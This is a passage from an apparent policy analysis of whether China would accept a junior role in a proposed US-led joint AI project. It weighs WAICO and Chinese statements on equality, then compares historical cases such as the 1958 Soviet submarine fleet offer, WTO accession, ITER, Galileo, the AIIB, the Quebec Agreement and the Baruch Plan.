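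Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the same event for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Xi's promises mostly concern training and applications, and would not give Cambodia a vote on what DeepSeek trains or how Huawei allocates its chips. China can call the members equal while keeping every important decision about its own AI, which suggests that Beijing sees equality more as formal standing than as shared control.

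WAICO's main tasks don't require that kind of control. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists them as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. A member that adopts Chinese standards may become more dependent on Chinese suppliers, but it doesn't have to close a training programme.

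#### Is WAICO a refusal in advance?

WAICO may be a sign that China would rather lead its own group than follow in someone else's. SESEC describes it as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* describes China as moving from competing in AI to trying to shape its global governance. In Larson and Shevchenko's terms, this is an attempt to excel in a different area, because China is seeking recognition for spreading AI to poorer countries while the US leads in the strongest models.

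But China gave up little to create WAICO. A thousand course places a year is a small expense for a country whose largest technology companies spend tens of billions of dollars on AI. Analysts writing for CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, disagree about WAICO's purpose. One thinks China's bid to lead AI governance has so far been more ambition than impact, but that ignoring it would hurt Europe. Another suggests that it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body.

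WAICO membership isn't exclusive. Its members Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have also joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group linked to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. China could remain in WAICO and take part in a joint project.

WAICO probably makes a junior role more embarrassing for China. Xi has told dozens of governments that AI governance should become fairer, and joining a project in which the US holds 52% of the votes would make that position harder to defend. China could reduce the embarrassment by obtaining something for WAICO's members, such as cheap access to the project's models. Forethought's plan already includes restricted access for countries in good standing, so Beijing could demand better terms for them and present its membership as a service to the developing world.

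### What China means by equality

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which it later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). The Initiative states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In it, China also opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercion, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI.

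Most later Chinese statements use similar language. When Li proposed WAICO, he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. In June 2026, officials used the launch of a government white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, to invite countries to join WAICO (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) cited the weak representation of developing countries as one argument for the organisation.

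Taken literally, these principles conflict with several parts of Forethought's plan. Nine countries would write the rules before China could apply, and members could vote to keep it out. A ban on training at home would limit the right to develop AI. The ban would also apply to American laboratories, so the inequality is in who decides on exceptions. China might object less to the ban if Beijing and Washington both had to approve any change.

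China doesn't oppose all unequal institutions. It has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council and shows no wish to give them up. It also belongs to ITER, the international fusion project, where the EU has 45% of the votes and every other member has about 10%, although Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that many issues there require unanimity. Beijing's language on equality is therefore better evidence that it would reject a role it sees as inferior than that it would reject weighted voting in general.

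The language also appeals to the developing countries whose support China wants at the UN, and Beijing gives up nothing by using it when nobody has offered it a junior role. A government that planned to bargain for 30% of the votes would have good reason to start by demanding equality.

### Self-reliance and the wish to stop following

Xi's statements on domestic technology are a better guide to policy, because officials and companies have to act on them. At a Communist Party Politburo meeting in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in AI and a national effort to overcome weaknesses in advanced chips and basic software. A state that builds its own version of every important component can more easily stay out of a joint project, but it can also join more safely, because it can resume its own work if the deal fails. The policy is therefore consistent with either accepting or refusing a junior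 role, though it suggests that China would resist terms that required it to dismantle what it had built.

The best-known statement against following came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that Chinese AI couldn't remain a follower forever. He said the real gap with the US was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people often cite. He described publishing DeepSeek's models as a cultural act more than a commercial one, and said that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work.

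Liang isn't an official, but his views have some influence in Beijing. He attended a meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek became famous. His remarks are about who does original research, not who has the most votes. A junior role might satisfy much of this ambition if Chinese scientists worked at the frontier of the joint project. Forethought's plan doesn't guarantee them such work. The project would hire one or more leading companies, and all of the plan's examples are Anglo-American.

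#### A different race

Some Chinese scholars deny that China and the US are in the same AI race. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues this in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In his account, the US concentrates money and chips in a few companies to make models as capable as possible, while China treats AI more as infrastructure. The state connects data centres, opens up industries for testing and spreads useful systems through the economy.

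Lu notes that Chinese strategy documents don't explicitly use the term AGI. He doesn't rank the American or Chinese approach above the other. He thinks the American approach favours sudden breakthroughs but risks committing the country to the wrong technical path, while the Chinese approach is more stable but harder to coordinate and less predictable in its timing.

Lu's view is the clearest example of what Larson and Shevchenko call social creativity, since he judges success by a standard on which China isn't behind. A government that shared his view might care less about ranking second in frontier research and find a junior role less humiliating. It might also see less reason to join, since China can already spread AI widely with its own open models.

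#### Turning down American chips

China's decisions about Nvidia's chips are more informative than speeches because refusing the chips means giving up computing power. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

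China was turning away chips even though it was short of compute. It lost less than it might appear, because the chips had been deliberately weakened and rejecting them created customers for Huawei. Beijing may have cared more about building up its own industry than about hidden devices.

If the suspicion was genuine, it would make chip tracking and kill switches harder to use in a joint project. They could look to Chinese security officials like the hidden controls that the regulator accused Nvidia of installing, unless Chinese engineers could inspect the hardware or build part of it.

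### Distrust of American promises

American policy on chip sales has changed often enough to make any long-term promise look unreliable. Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. It eased the rules for the more powerful H200 in January 2026, then restricted rented chips in November. Even without assuming bad faith, a Chinese negotiator could doubt that the US would supply chips to a junior member for ten years, because a new president or a vote in Congress could end the supply.

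Chinese scholars also question American motives. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls the American campaign against distillation politicised and accuses the US of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had used distillation to build their early models Alpaca and Vicuna. The American coding company behind Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, and confirmed this only after outside developers noticed Kimi's name in the software. Anthropic, one of the companies alleging distillation, had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

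The comparison is weaker than Fudan suggests, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint concerns fake accounts and a service it doesn't sell in China. The argument is still evidence of how Chinese experts interpret American policy. Fudan argues that Washington increasingly uses security as a tool against competitors, and that China should respond by becoming self-reliant in chips, data and models.

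A joint project would face the same suspicion. Its main justification is safety, and it would ask China to stop its largest training runs. Anyone who believes the US uses safety to restrain competitors could see the project as a more ambitious export control. China would have more reason to believe the safety case if American laboratories slowed down first, or if Chinese scientists helped decide which systems were dangerous.

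Existing American coalitions add to the problem. In December 2025, the US launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, with friendly countries including Japan, South Korea and the UK. All three are also founders in Forethought's plan, so China's objection to exclusive groups could apply to that plan almost unchanged.

AsiaOne reported that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not offering access to them online, and it exempts technology already public. If the rules take effect, a Chinese company might need government permission to contribute its best unpublished methods to a joint project. The draft also suggests that Beijing believes it has technology worth withholding, which is hard to reconcile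 with a very pessimistic view of its own position.

Chinese companies rely on American technology when it suits them. They rent Nvidia chips abroad, and developers have worked hard to get access to Claude despite knowing that Anthropic could cut them off. They accept this dependence because they also have their own models and some domestic chips. Distrust may therefore be less of an obstacle to China using a shared system than to China giving up its own models and chips. A junior role that let China keep a sizeable programme of its own would require much less trust in Washington.

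### Agreements between Beijing and Washington

The two governments have continued to negotiate about AI despite the distrust. Most of the early steps in the table come from an essay by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in the collection by Xiao and colleagues.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government meeting on AI, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Xi and Joe Biden agree that humans must control nuclear weapons |
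| 2025 | After a meeting in Busan, both sides say they will continue to cooperate on AI |
| May 2026 | Xi and Trump agree in Beijing to start a new government dialogue |
| September 2026 | The governments set up a regular exchange and agree on a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Xi and Trump agree that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI |

Every item applies to both countries in the same way. Neither has more votes, and neither has agreed to stop developing anything. These agreements are good evidence that China will work with the US on AI as an equal, but almost none of how it would respond to a lesser role. China also gave up fairly little by making them. It promised not to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, which it didn't want to do anyway.

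The agreements could still affect how China responds to a later offer. If the incident channel works for several years, each side will learn whether the other reports accidents promptly and honestly. Shared methods for testing models would also help a junior member check what the leading member was doing. Both could make China think betrayal is less likely, though they wouldn't necessarily reduce its dislike of junior rank.

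#### Chinese support for joint work

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wants the two governments to go further on safety and thinks some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. She proposes joint discussions of testing, better communication about major incidents and confidence-building measures for military AI. Her centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and she reports that experts on both sides share many concerns.

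Sun suggests that China and the US think of themselves as sharing a risk instead of only competing over a technology. He believes no global framework can work without both of them, but he doesn't want a "G2" in which they manage the world's affairs together. This position would make a joint project awkward even if Beijing had half the votes, since China would seem to be abandoning the developing countries it claims to speak for.

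Some Chinese scientists support stronger limits. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The ban would apply to everyone, so their signatures don't show that either would accept American control of the research.

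None of these experts proposes that China join an AI project as the junior partner. Qi Haotian's essay on military AI, in the same Tsinghua collection, comes closest to the question. He sees a strong case for managing risks together, because each side's efforts to stay ahead could leave both less secure. But he thinks neither country is willing or likely to volunteer concessions on military advantage.

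Joining Forethought's project would require such a concession. Frontier models can plan cyberattacks and analyse intelligence as well as write software, so giving up its largest training runs would also limit what China's armed forces might have later. A ban on military use of the shared models would help only if China could enforce it against the country that owns half the data centres.

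## China's past choices when offered a lesser role

China has been offered a lesser role several times, in weapons, trade, science and finance. Each decision brought China gains or losses, unlike its speeches about equality. It refused a half share in a submarine fleet, accepted harsher trade rules than other countries did, and twice built an alternative to an organisation it had joined.

### Two Soviet offers in 1958

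In 1958 the Soviet Union was China's main ally and far ahead of it in military technology. The Soviets had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and were building nuclear-powered submarines, while China had neither.

In April the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed a jointly owned radio station on the Chinese coast. The Soviet navy needed it to communicate with submarines in the Pacific, and the Chinese navy wanted one too. Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024) report in *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* that Moscow offered to pay 70% of the 110 million rouble cost. China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, put the Soviet contribution at 70 million roubles, or about 64%. By either figure, China would have paid about a third of the cost.

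Mao Zedong wanted the station, but he insisted that China own it and pay its full cost. He was willing to let both countries use it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, flew to Beijing on July 31 and suggested a loan. According to the Soviet minutes, Wilson Center's *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958), Mao replied that China wouldn't build the station at all if Khrushchev insisted on helping. Three days later the two governments signed an agreement on Chinese terms.

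The idea of a joint fleet made Mao much angrier. In June, China had asked for Soviet help building a navy with submarines. On July 21 the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, proposed a fleet that the two countries would own equally and that would use ports along the Chinese coast. Mao asked who would be in charge, and Yudin couldn't tell him.

Mao summoned Soviet ambassador Yudin again the next day and lectured him for five hours. According to the University of Maryland's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), Mao asked sarcastically whether the two countries should also share ownership of China's army, industry and schools. He said that China would eventually build its own fleet, so it wasn't in its interest to "play a minor role", and he withdrew the request for nuclear submarines.

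Mao didn't see a half share in the proposed joint submarine fleet as equal, because the Soviet Union would have supplied the submarines and the knowledge of how to run them, while China supplied the coastline. Beijing could likewise see itself as the junior partner in a joint AI project, even with half the votes, if Americans were the only ones who could operate the data centres.

Mao did accept close military cooperation on other terms. In a war, Soviet forces could use any Chinese port or base, and Chinese forces could use Soviet ones such as Vladivostok. The host country would generally be in command. Mao wanted China's right to operate on Soviet territory put in writing, even if China never used it, because he saw it as a question of equality.

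Khrushchev insisted in Beijing that he had never proposed a joint fleet and that his ambassador, Yudin, had misunderstood him. He agreed with Mao that two countries couldn't command one fleet. But he later recalled that Soviet leaders had considered a submarine base on the Chinese coast, in exchange for a Chinese base in the Arctic. Pantsov and Pivovarov say nobody knows what he told Yudin.

China had accepted joint ownership when it was weaker. In 1950 and 1951 it set up four companies with the Soviet Union, in aviation, oil, metals and shipbuilding, and Soviet forces stayed at Port Arthur on its coast. Mao told Yudin that Stalin had pressed China into these arrangements. By 1958, when Mao refused a similar Soviet offer, his government was much more secure and its army had fought the US in Korea. Khrushchev had also closed the joint companies, so a new one looked like a return to Stalin's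 methods.

The refusal delayed China's first nuclear-powered submarine by several years. In February 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build conventional submarines and other vessels, but not nuclear-powered ones. China launched its first nuclear-powered submarine in 1970.

### Nuclear aid, promised and withdrawn

China had already accepted a junior position in another Soviet programme. Under an agreement of October 15, 1957, the Soviet Union promised it a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help designing a test site. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues from Chinese and Russian archives that Khrushchev agreed mainly to repay Mao for supporting him against his rivals in Moscow. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, he had hesitated at first because sharing the technology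 could weaken Soviet military superiority within the communist bloc.

Soviet aid was generous but kept China well behind. Soviet lecturers could describe only a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he was responsible for. The R-2 missiles China received were already out of service in the Soviet Union. Nie Rongzhen, who led China's weapons research, concluded that Moscow wanted to stay far ahead by passing on outdated equipment.

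China's 1957 agreement with the Soviet Union resembles the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader shares its older discoveries and the follower stops its own research in return. But China never stopped its own research. In October 1956, a year before the agreement, Nie told colleagues that missile research would continue with or without Soviet help.

Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao could drag him into a war with the US. Then an American Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding, and the Chinese took months to hand it over to the Soviets for study, with a crucial part missing.

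Soviet officials had loaded the model bomb into sealed railway wagons but never received the order to send it. On June 20, 1959, Moscow wrote that delivering the bomb could wreck talks with the US and Britain on banning nuclear tests, and that it would reconsider in about two years. By late August 1960, every Soviet nuclear specialist had left China, taking important blueprints with them.

The Soviet Union had withdrawn its promise of a model bomb after 20 months. Of the 30 nuclear projects it had agreed to help build, nine were complete that September, and another nine had to close because the equipment and materials never arrived. China named its bomb project 596 after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959.

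China still gained a lot from the Soviet agreements. Its main research institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when the leading Soviet adviser arrived in 1957 and 6,000 when he left in 1959. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, just over five years after the letter, although Premier Zhou Enlai had expected to need eight. Shen and Xia believe that a test in 1964 would have been impossible without the agreements, and that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme but may have strengthened Mao's resolve.

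A Chinese official could conclude from this episode that a stronger partner may break its word as soon as its interests change. The official could also conclude that a deal can be worth making even if the partner later breaks it, as long as the weaker side keeps the trained people, the factories and the knowledge.

### Harsher terms at the World Trade Organization

China spent 15 years negotiating its entry to the world trading system. It became the 143rd member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 11, 2001, according to the American trade lawyer Terence Stewart. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) compares China's terms of entry with those of the 15 other countries and territories that had joined since 1995. The others' agreements had a standard main text of no more than two pages, while China's ran to 11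 pages, with nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from a separate report.

Some of the obligations applied only to China. The agreement, WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), and the report attached to it included these:

- For 15 years, other members could disregard Chinese prices when deciding whether China was selling goods abroad unfairly cheaply, unless the producers showed that they worked under market conditions. This made it easier to impose extra duties.
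- For 12 years, a member could restrict a Chinese product whose imports were rising fast enough to disrupt its market.
- The WTO would review China's compliance every year for eight years and once more by the tenth.
- China had to translate all its trade laws and regulations into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of bringing them into force.

Qin thought China was almost certain to break some of these rules, and an American government report soon found that China was behind with the translations. Some special rules on subsidies had no end date. Before China joined, some members had warned that extra obligations for newcomers could create two classes of membership.

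China was treated harshly partly because of its strength. According to the negotiators' report, posted on the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance site, some members thought China's economy was too large and growing too fast for it to receive all the usual concessions for developing countries, and they preferred to decide case by case.

Beijing accepted because it expected to gain far more than it gave up. China was already the world's sixth-largest exporter, with 4.3% of the total, and would be the largest by 2009. WTO membership gave it more secure access to foreign markets. The US granted it permanent normal trade relations from January 1, 2002, which ended Washington's yearly debate over whether to renew China's trade status. Some Chinese leaders, including Premier Zhu Rongji, also wanted outside pressure for reforms at home.

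China joined the WTO with the same formal rank as other members. Each member has one vote, and they normally decide by consensus. But China had to follow stricter rules than other members, and most of the harshest ones were set to expire.

The dispute continued after the written 15-year limit expired in December 2016, as the US and the EU still found ways to disregard Chinese prices. China brought a complaint against the EU but let it lapse in 2020. A Chinese negotiator might therefore want more than an expiry date in a treaty before accepting a temporary junior role in AI.

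### An equal share with the US in ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France that should show whether nuclear fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. The US, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began planning it in the 1980s. China entered the negotiations in 2003 and signed the agreement in 2006 with the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. As host, the EU pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members pay about 9% each.

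China is therefore junior to the EU but not to the US, even though American fusion research began much earlier. Members contribute mostly components, not cash, so Chinese factories gain experience by building parts of the reactor. Every member can also use the knowledge that the project produces. China didn't have to give up anything at home. Its own experimental reactor in Hefei, EAST, started operating the year China signed the agreement, and China has since begun work on larger ones.

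Beijing clearly likes these terms, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a project in which the US held 52% of the votes. Fusion power is also decades from widespread use, and ITER's members don't expect the project to give any of them power over the others.

### Joining while building an alternative

#### Galileo and BeiDou

In October 2003 China agreed to invest about €200 million in Galileo, the satellite navigation system that the EU was planning as an alternative to America's GPS. Galileo had no satellites in orbit at the time, while China already had three from its own BeiDou system, though they covered only its region.

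China received research contracts and a seat in the organisation that managed Galileo's development. But the EU let only its own members use the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. At the end of 2006, it replaced the development organisation with an EU agency that did not include China.

China launched the first satellite of a much larger BeiDou system in April 2007 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. It planned to use some of the same frequencies as Galileo's secure signal, which made it difficult for Europe to jam the Chinese signal in a conflict without disrupting its own.

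China launched its first BeiDou satellites three years before it joined Galileo. Europe's treatment of China is often given as the reason it built a rival system, but may explain only some of the urgency. Beijing may have planned a global system all along and seen Galileo as a cheap way to learn. Either way, China could return to BeiDou when the partnership failed, because nobody had asked it to stop developing the system.

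#### The IMF and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

A country's votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) depend mostly on the money it contributes, which depends on a quota that the members agree on. China has about a sixth of the world economy but only about 6% of the votes. The US has about 16.5%. Because the biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, the US alone can block them.

Members of the International Monetary Fund agreed in 2010 to raise China's share in the fund from just under 4%. The reform needed American approval, which Congress didn't give until December 2015. In the meantime, Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in January 2016. Britain and Germany joined although Washington had urged its allies to stay out.

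China has about 26% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and the biggest decisions need 75%, so China can block them alone, much as the United States can in the IMF. The AIIB shows that China accepts unequal votes when it has the largest share, though the World AI Cooperation Organization's voting rule may still be unclear.

China stayed in the IMF, and the AIIB isn't a real substitute for it. The new bank lends for projects such as railways and power plants, so it competes more with the World Bank. In 2014 China also joined Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa in a $100 billion emergency fund, pledging $41 billion. But under the fund's original rules, a member could borrow more than 30% of its allowance only if it also had an IMF programme. This fits Lipscy's argument that the IMF is hard to replace.

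### When the US makes no offer

Sometimes China is not offered a role at all. Since 2011, an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special approval. The law reflects fears that China would acquire military technology. China has never taken part in the International Space Station, and it completed its own space station in 2022.

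China's space programme would probably have built a station anyway, so the law was at most part of the reason it did. But the law shows how Congress could prevent a joint AI project even if both presidents wanted one.

### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Offer | China's share | Who ranked higher | China's main gain | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aid, 1957 | No say over the Soviet programme | Soviet Union | Knowledge and equipment for its own bomb | Accepted |
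| Radio station, 1958 | About a third of the cost | Soviet Union | Contact with submarines | Refused, then agreed as sole owner |
| Submarine fleet, 1958 | Half | Equal on paper | Use of advanced submarines | Refused |
| WTO, 2001 | One vote, with harsher rules | Nobody in votes | Export markets | Accepted |
| Galileo, 2003 | Small investor, no secure signal | EU | Technology and contracts | Joined, then built a rival |
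| ITER, 2006 | About 9% | EU | Knowledge for its own programme | Accepted |
| IMF | About 6% of votes | US | Influence and emergency loans | Stayed, but built alternatives |

China was much more willing to join when it gained knowledge or wealth that it could keep if the arrangement ended. The size of its share explains very little, since it turned down half of a joint submarine fleet but accepted about a tenth of the ITER reactor. Soviet scientists couldn't take back what they had taught, and China keeps the skills its factories gain by making components for ITER. The joint fleet would have given China the use of submarines but perhaps not the ability to build them.

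China also cared about military control. It accepted help with the atomic bomb because the bomb would be its own. It refused to share command of submarines in peacetime, and it didn't rely on Europe for satellite signals that its armed forces might need in a war. For the same reason, China would probably object to depending on American data centres for a frontier model.

It's harder to tell how much it matters to China whether the US ranks above it, because China has seldom had to accept the US as the senior partner. The US has no more votes than China in the WTO and pays no more than China for ITER. The clearest exceptions are the satellite organisation Intelsat, which China joined in the 1970s, and the IMF. China's government took over the country's IMF seat in 1980, when its economy was small and joining gave it international recognition. Neither decision is a good guide to how China would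 respond to American leadership in AI today.

None of the seven offers required China to close a national programme. China worked on its own bomb while receiving Soviet aid, its own fusion reactors while in ITER and its own navigation satellites while in Galileo. The closest demand came in 1958 and 1959, when Moscow asked it to support limits on nuclear weapons that could have left China without any. China didn't answer the 1958 request for a ban on production and testing. Shen and Xia recount that when Moscow asked about the spread of nuclear weapons the next year, Beijing replied that it expected the promised equipment. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of five recognised nuclear powers.

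Forethought's plan would therefore combine several features that China has resisted. It would put the US in charge of a technology with major military uses, give later members no part of the weights and stop China's largest training runs. Mao agreed to let the Soviet navy use the radio station once China owned it, which suggests that China might accept a data centre it owned and operated for the project more readily than a larger vote over American data centres.

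### How much seven cases can prove

China accepted five of the seven offers, counting its first answer in each case. If these were a random sample of independent decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate would be about 29% to 96%. The cases are much less informative than that because historians remember the dramatic ones, three of the seven come from a single alliance within a year, and several explanations fit so few decisions.

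Governments also tend to make offers they expect the other side to accept, so Moscow and Washington may never have made the proposals that China would have refused most firmly. If so, past cases would make China look more willing to accept junior roles than it is.

China's motives are uncertain even in the best-documented case, the Soviet proposal for a joint fleet. Mao wanted to tape his second conversation with Yudin, but the recorder failed. The published Chinese minutes come from an official selection of Mao's diplomatic papers, and Soviet officials edited their minutes of the later talks before circulating them. Yudin suspected that the Chinese had gathered their complaints in advance, so some of Mao's anger may have been a tactic. If so, it worked, because Khrushchev came to Beijing and dropped the proposal.

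China is also closer to the leader in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. It tested its first atomic bomb 15 years after the Soviet Union did, while its best AI models trail American ones by months. Bargaining theory predicts that a country this close behind will demand more than one far behind. China's past acceptance of lesser roles may therefore overstate its willingness to take a junior role in AI, unless its leaders come to believe that the US is pulling away.

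## How other trailing powers answered similar offers

China has rarely had to decide whether to accept the US as the senior partner, but other countries have. Between 1941 and 1964, the US invited Britain, the Soviet Union, France and much of Western Europe into arrangements it expected to lead. Most of these concerned nuclear weapons, which are a closer analogy to frontier AI than trade or fusion research.

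### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain was ahead at first. In July 1941 its scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and by September it had become the first country to decide to build one. According to Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, President Franklin Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought their science was better. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, had already warned that the owner of a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else, and he didn't want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

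A year later the Americans had begun the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Waiting can benefit a trailing power if the offer stays open, but by then American officials had become reluctant to let British scientists join.

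Roosevelt and Churchill finally agreed on terms in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) contained these provisions:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or share information about it, without the other's consent.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree on the work programme and allocate scarce materials. Three of its six members were American, two were British and one was Canadian.
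- Scientists working on the same problems would share everything, but the exchange of information about large plants would depend on special arrangements approved by the committee.
- The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

On paper, Britain had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, and in July 1945 it formally consented to the bombing of Japan. Nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped the attack, since the bombs, the aircraft and the airfield were all American.

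Britain also paused its own programme and moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). China would find this concession the hardest to make.

#### The cut-off

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy would continue after the war until both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his government, and he died the following April. In November 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada.

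The two sides soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain wanted help building reactors to make plutonium, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that it had earned this by giving up its own work during the war. Truman replied that he had promised only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be exposed in a future war, and that a new secret agreement would damage United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy.

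U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) banned any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. An American who passed on restricted data to help a foreign country, including Britain, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The law made an exception for treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later. The Quebec Agreement did not qualify because it was a secret deal between two leaders. The Truman administration had to explain it to a congressional committee in 1947, and the British government published the text only in 1954, as UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) records.

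Britain still had some leverage because it received half of the uranium available to the two countries. By late 1947 it had more than it needed, while the American programme was short. A new arrangement in January 1948 gave the US most of the ore and cancelled the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's right to consent. In return, the US would share information in nine areas. Arneson admits that it shared less than Britain wanted. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended any small prospect of a joint programme. The US Congress slightly loosened the rules on sharing in *Public Law 235* (1951).

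Britain secretly started its own bomb programme in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but full cooperation with the United States returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington.

#### Was Britain wrong to join?

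Britain was probably right to join the Manhattan Project, even though the US shut it out a year after the bomb worked. It couldn't have built a bomb by itself during the war, so it gave up little by pausing its own programme. It also got back scientists who had learned a great deal, including William Penney, who worked at the project's Los Alamos weapons laboratory and later led the design of the British bomb. China already has strong models of its own, so it would give up much more by stopping its largest training runs.

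Britain lost the rights Roosevelt promised it in 1943 without anyone in Washington having to plan a betrayal. Roosevelt died, spies were discovered, and Congress passed a law without most of its members knowing what he had promised. A Chinese negotiator could reduce this risk by insisting on a Senate-approved treaty, but American courts generally apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. Physical control of weights or chips wouldn't depend on a court ruling.

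### The Soviet Union, the veto and the Baruch Plan

In 1945 the Soviet Union joined the United Nations, where it expected to lose most votes. Stalin's diplomats had asked for a seat for each of the 16 Soviet republics and settled for three, so even with its allies the Soviet Union had only about six of the original 51 votes in the General Assembly. On the Security Council, which could order sanctions or military action, it was one of 11 members.

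The veto made this acceptable to Moscow. Council decisions on matters of substance needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so the Soviet Union could block any action against itself or its allies. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an article from the period, called the veto a "great comfort and reassurance" to the Soviets against a usually hostile majority. They had also wanted the power to veto discussion of a dispute, but Stalin dropped that demand in June 1945. He could accept a limited veto as long as it covered the use of force.

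#### What Baruch offered

A year later, the US proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The first version came from a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. They proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a decisive advantage over the others. Forethought's plan to divide data centres between the US and other founders is based on similar reasoning.

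Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it. According to Rydell's *Going for Baruch*, Baruch's most important addition was a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. A later draft of the rule, quoted in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, said that no legal right "by 'veto' or otherwise" should protect a country that deliberately broke the treaty. Baruch also wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.

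The order of the steps also favoured the US. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the US would reduce its stock of bombs only after each stage of international control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the US could learn Soviet secrets in the early stages and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

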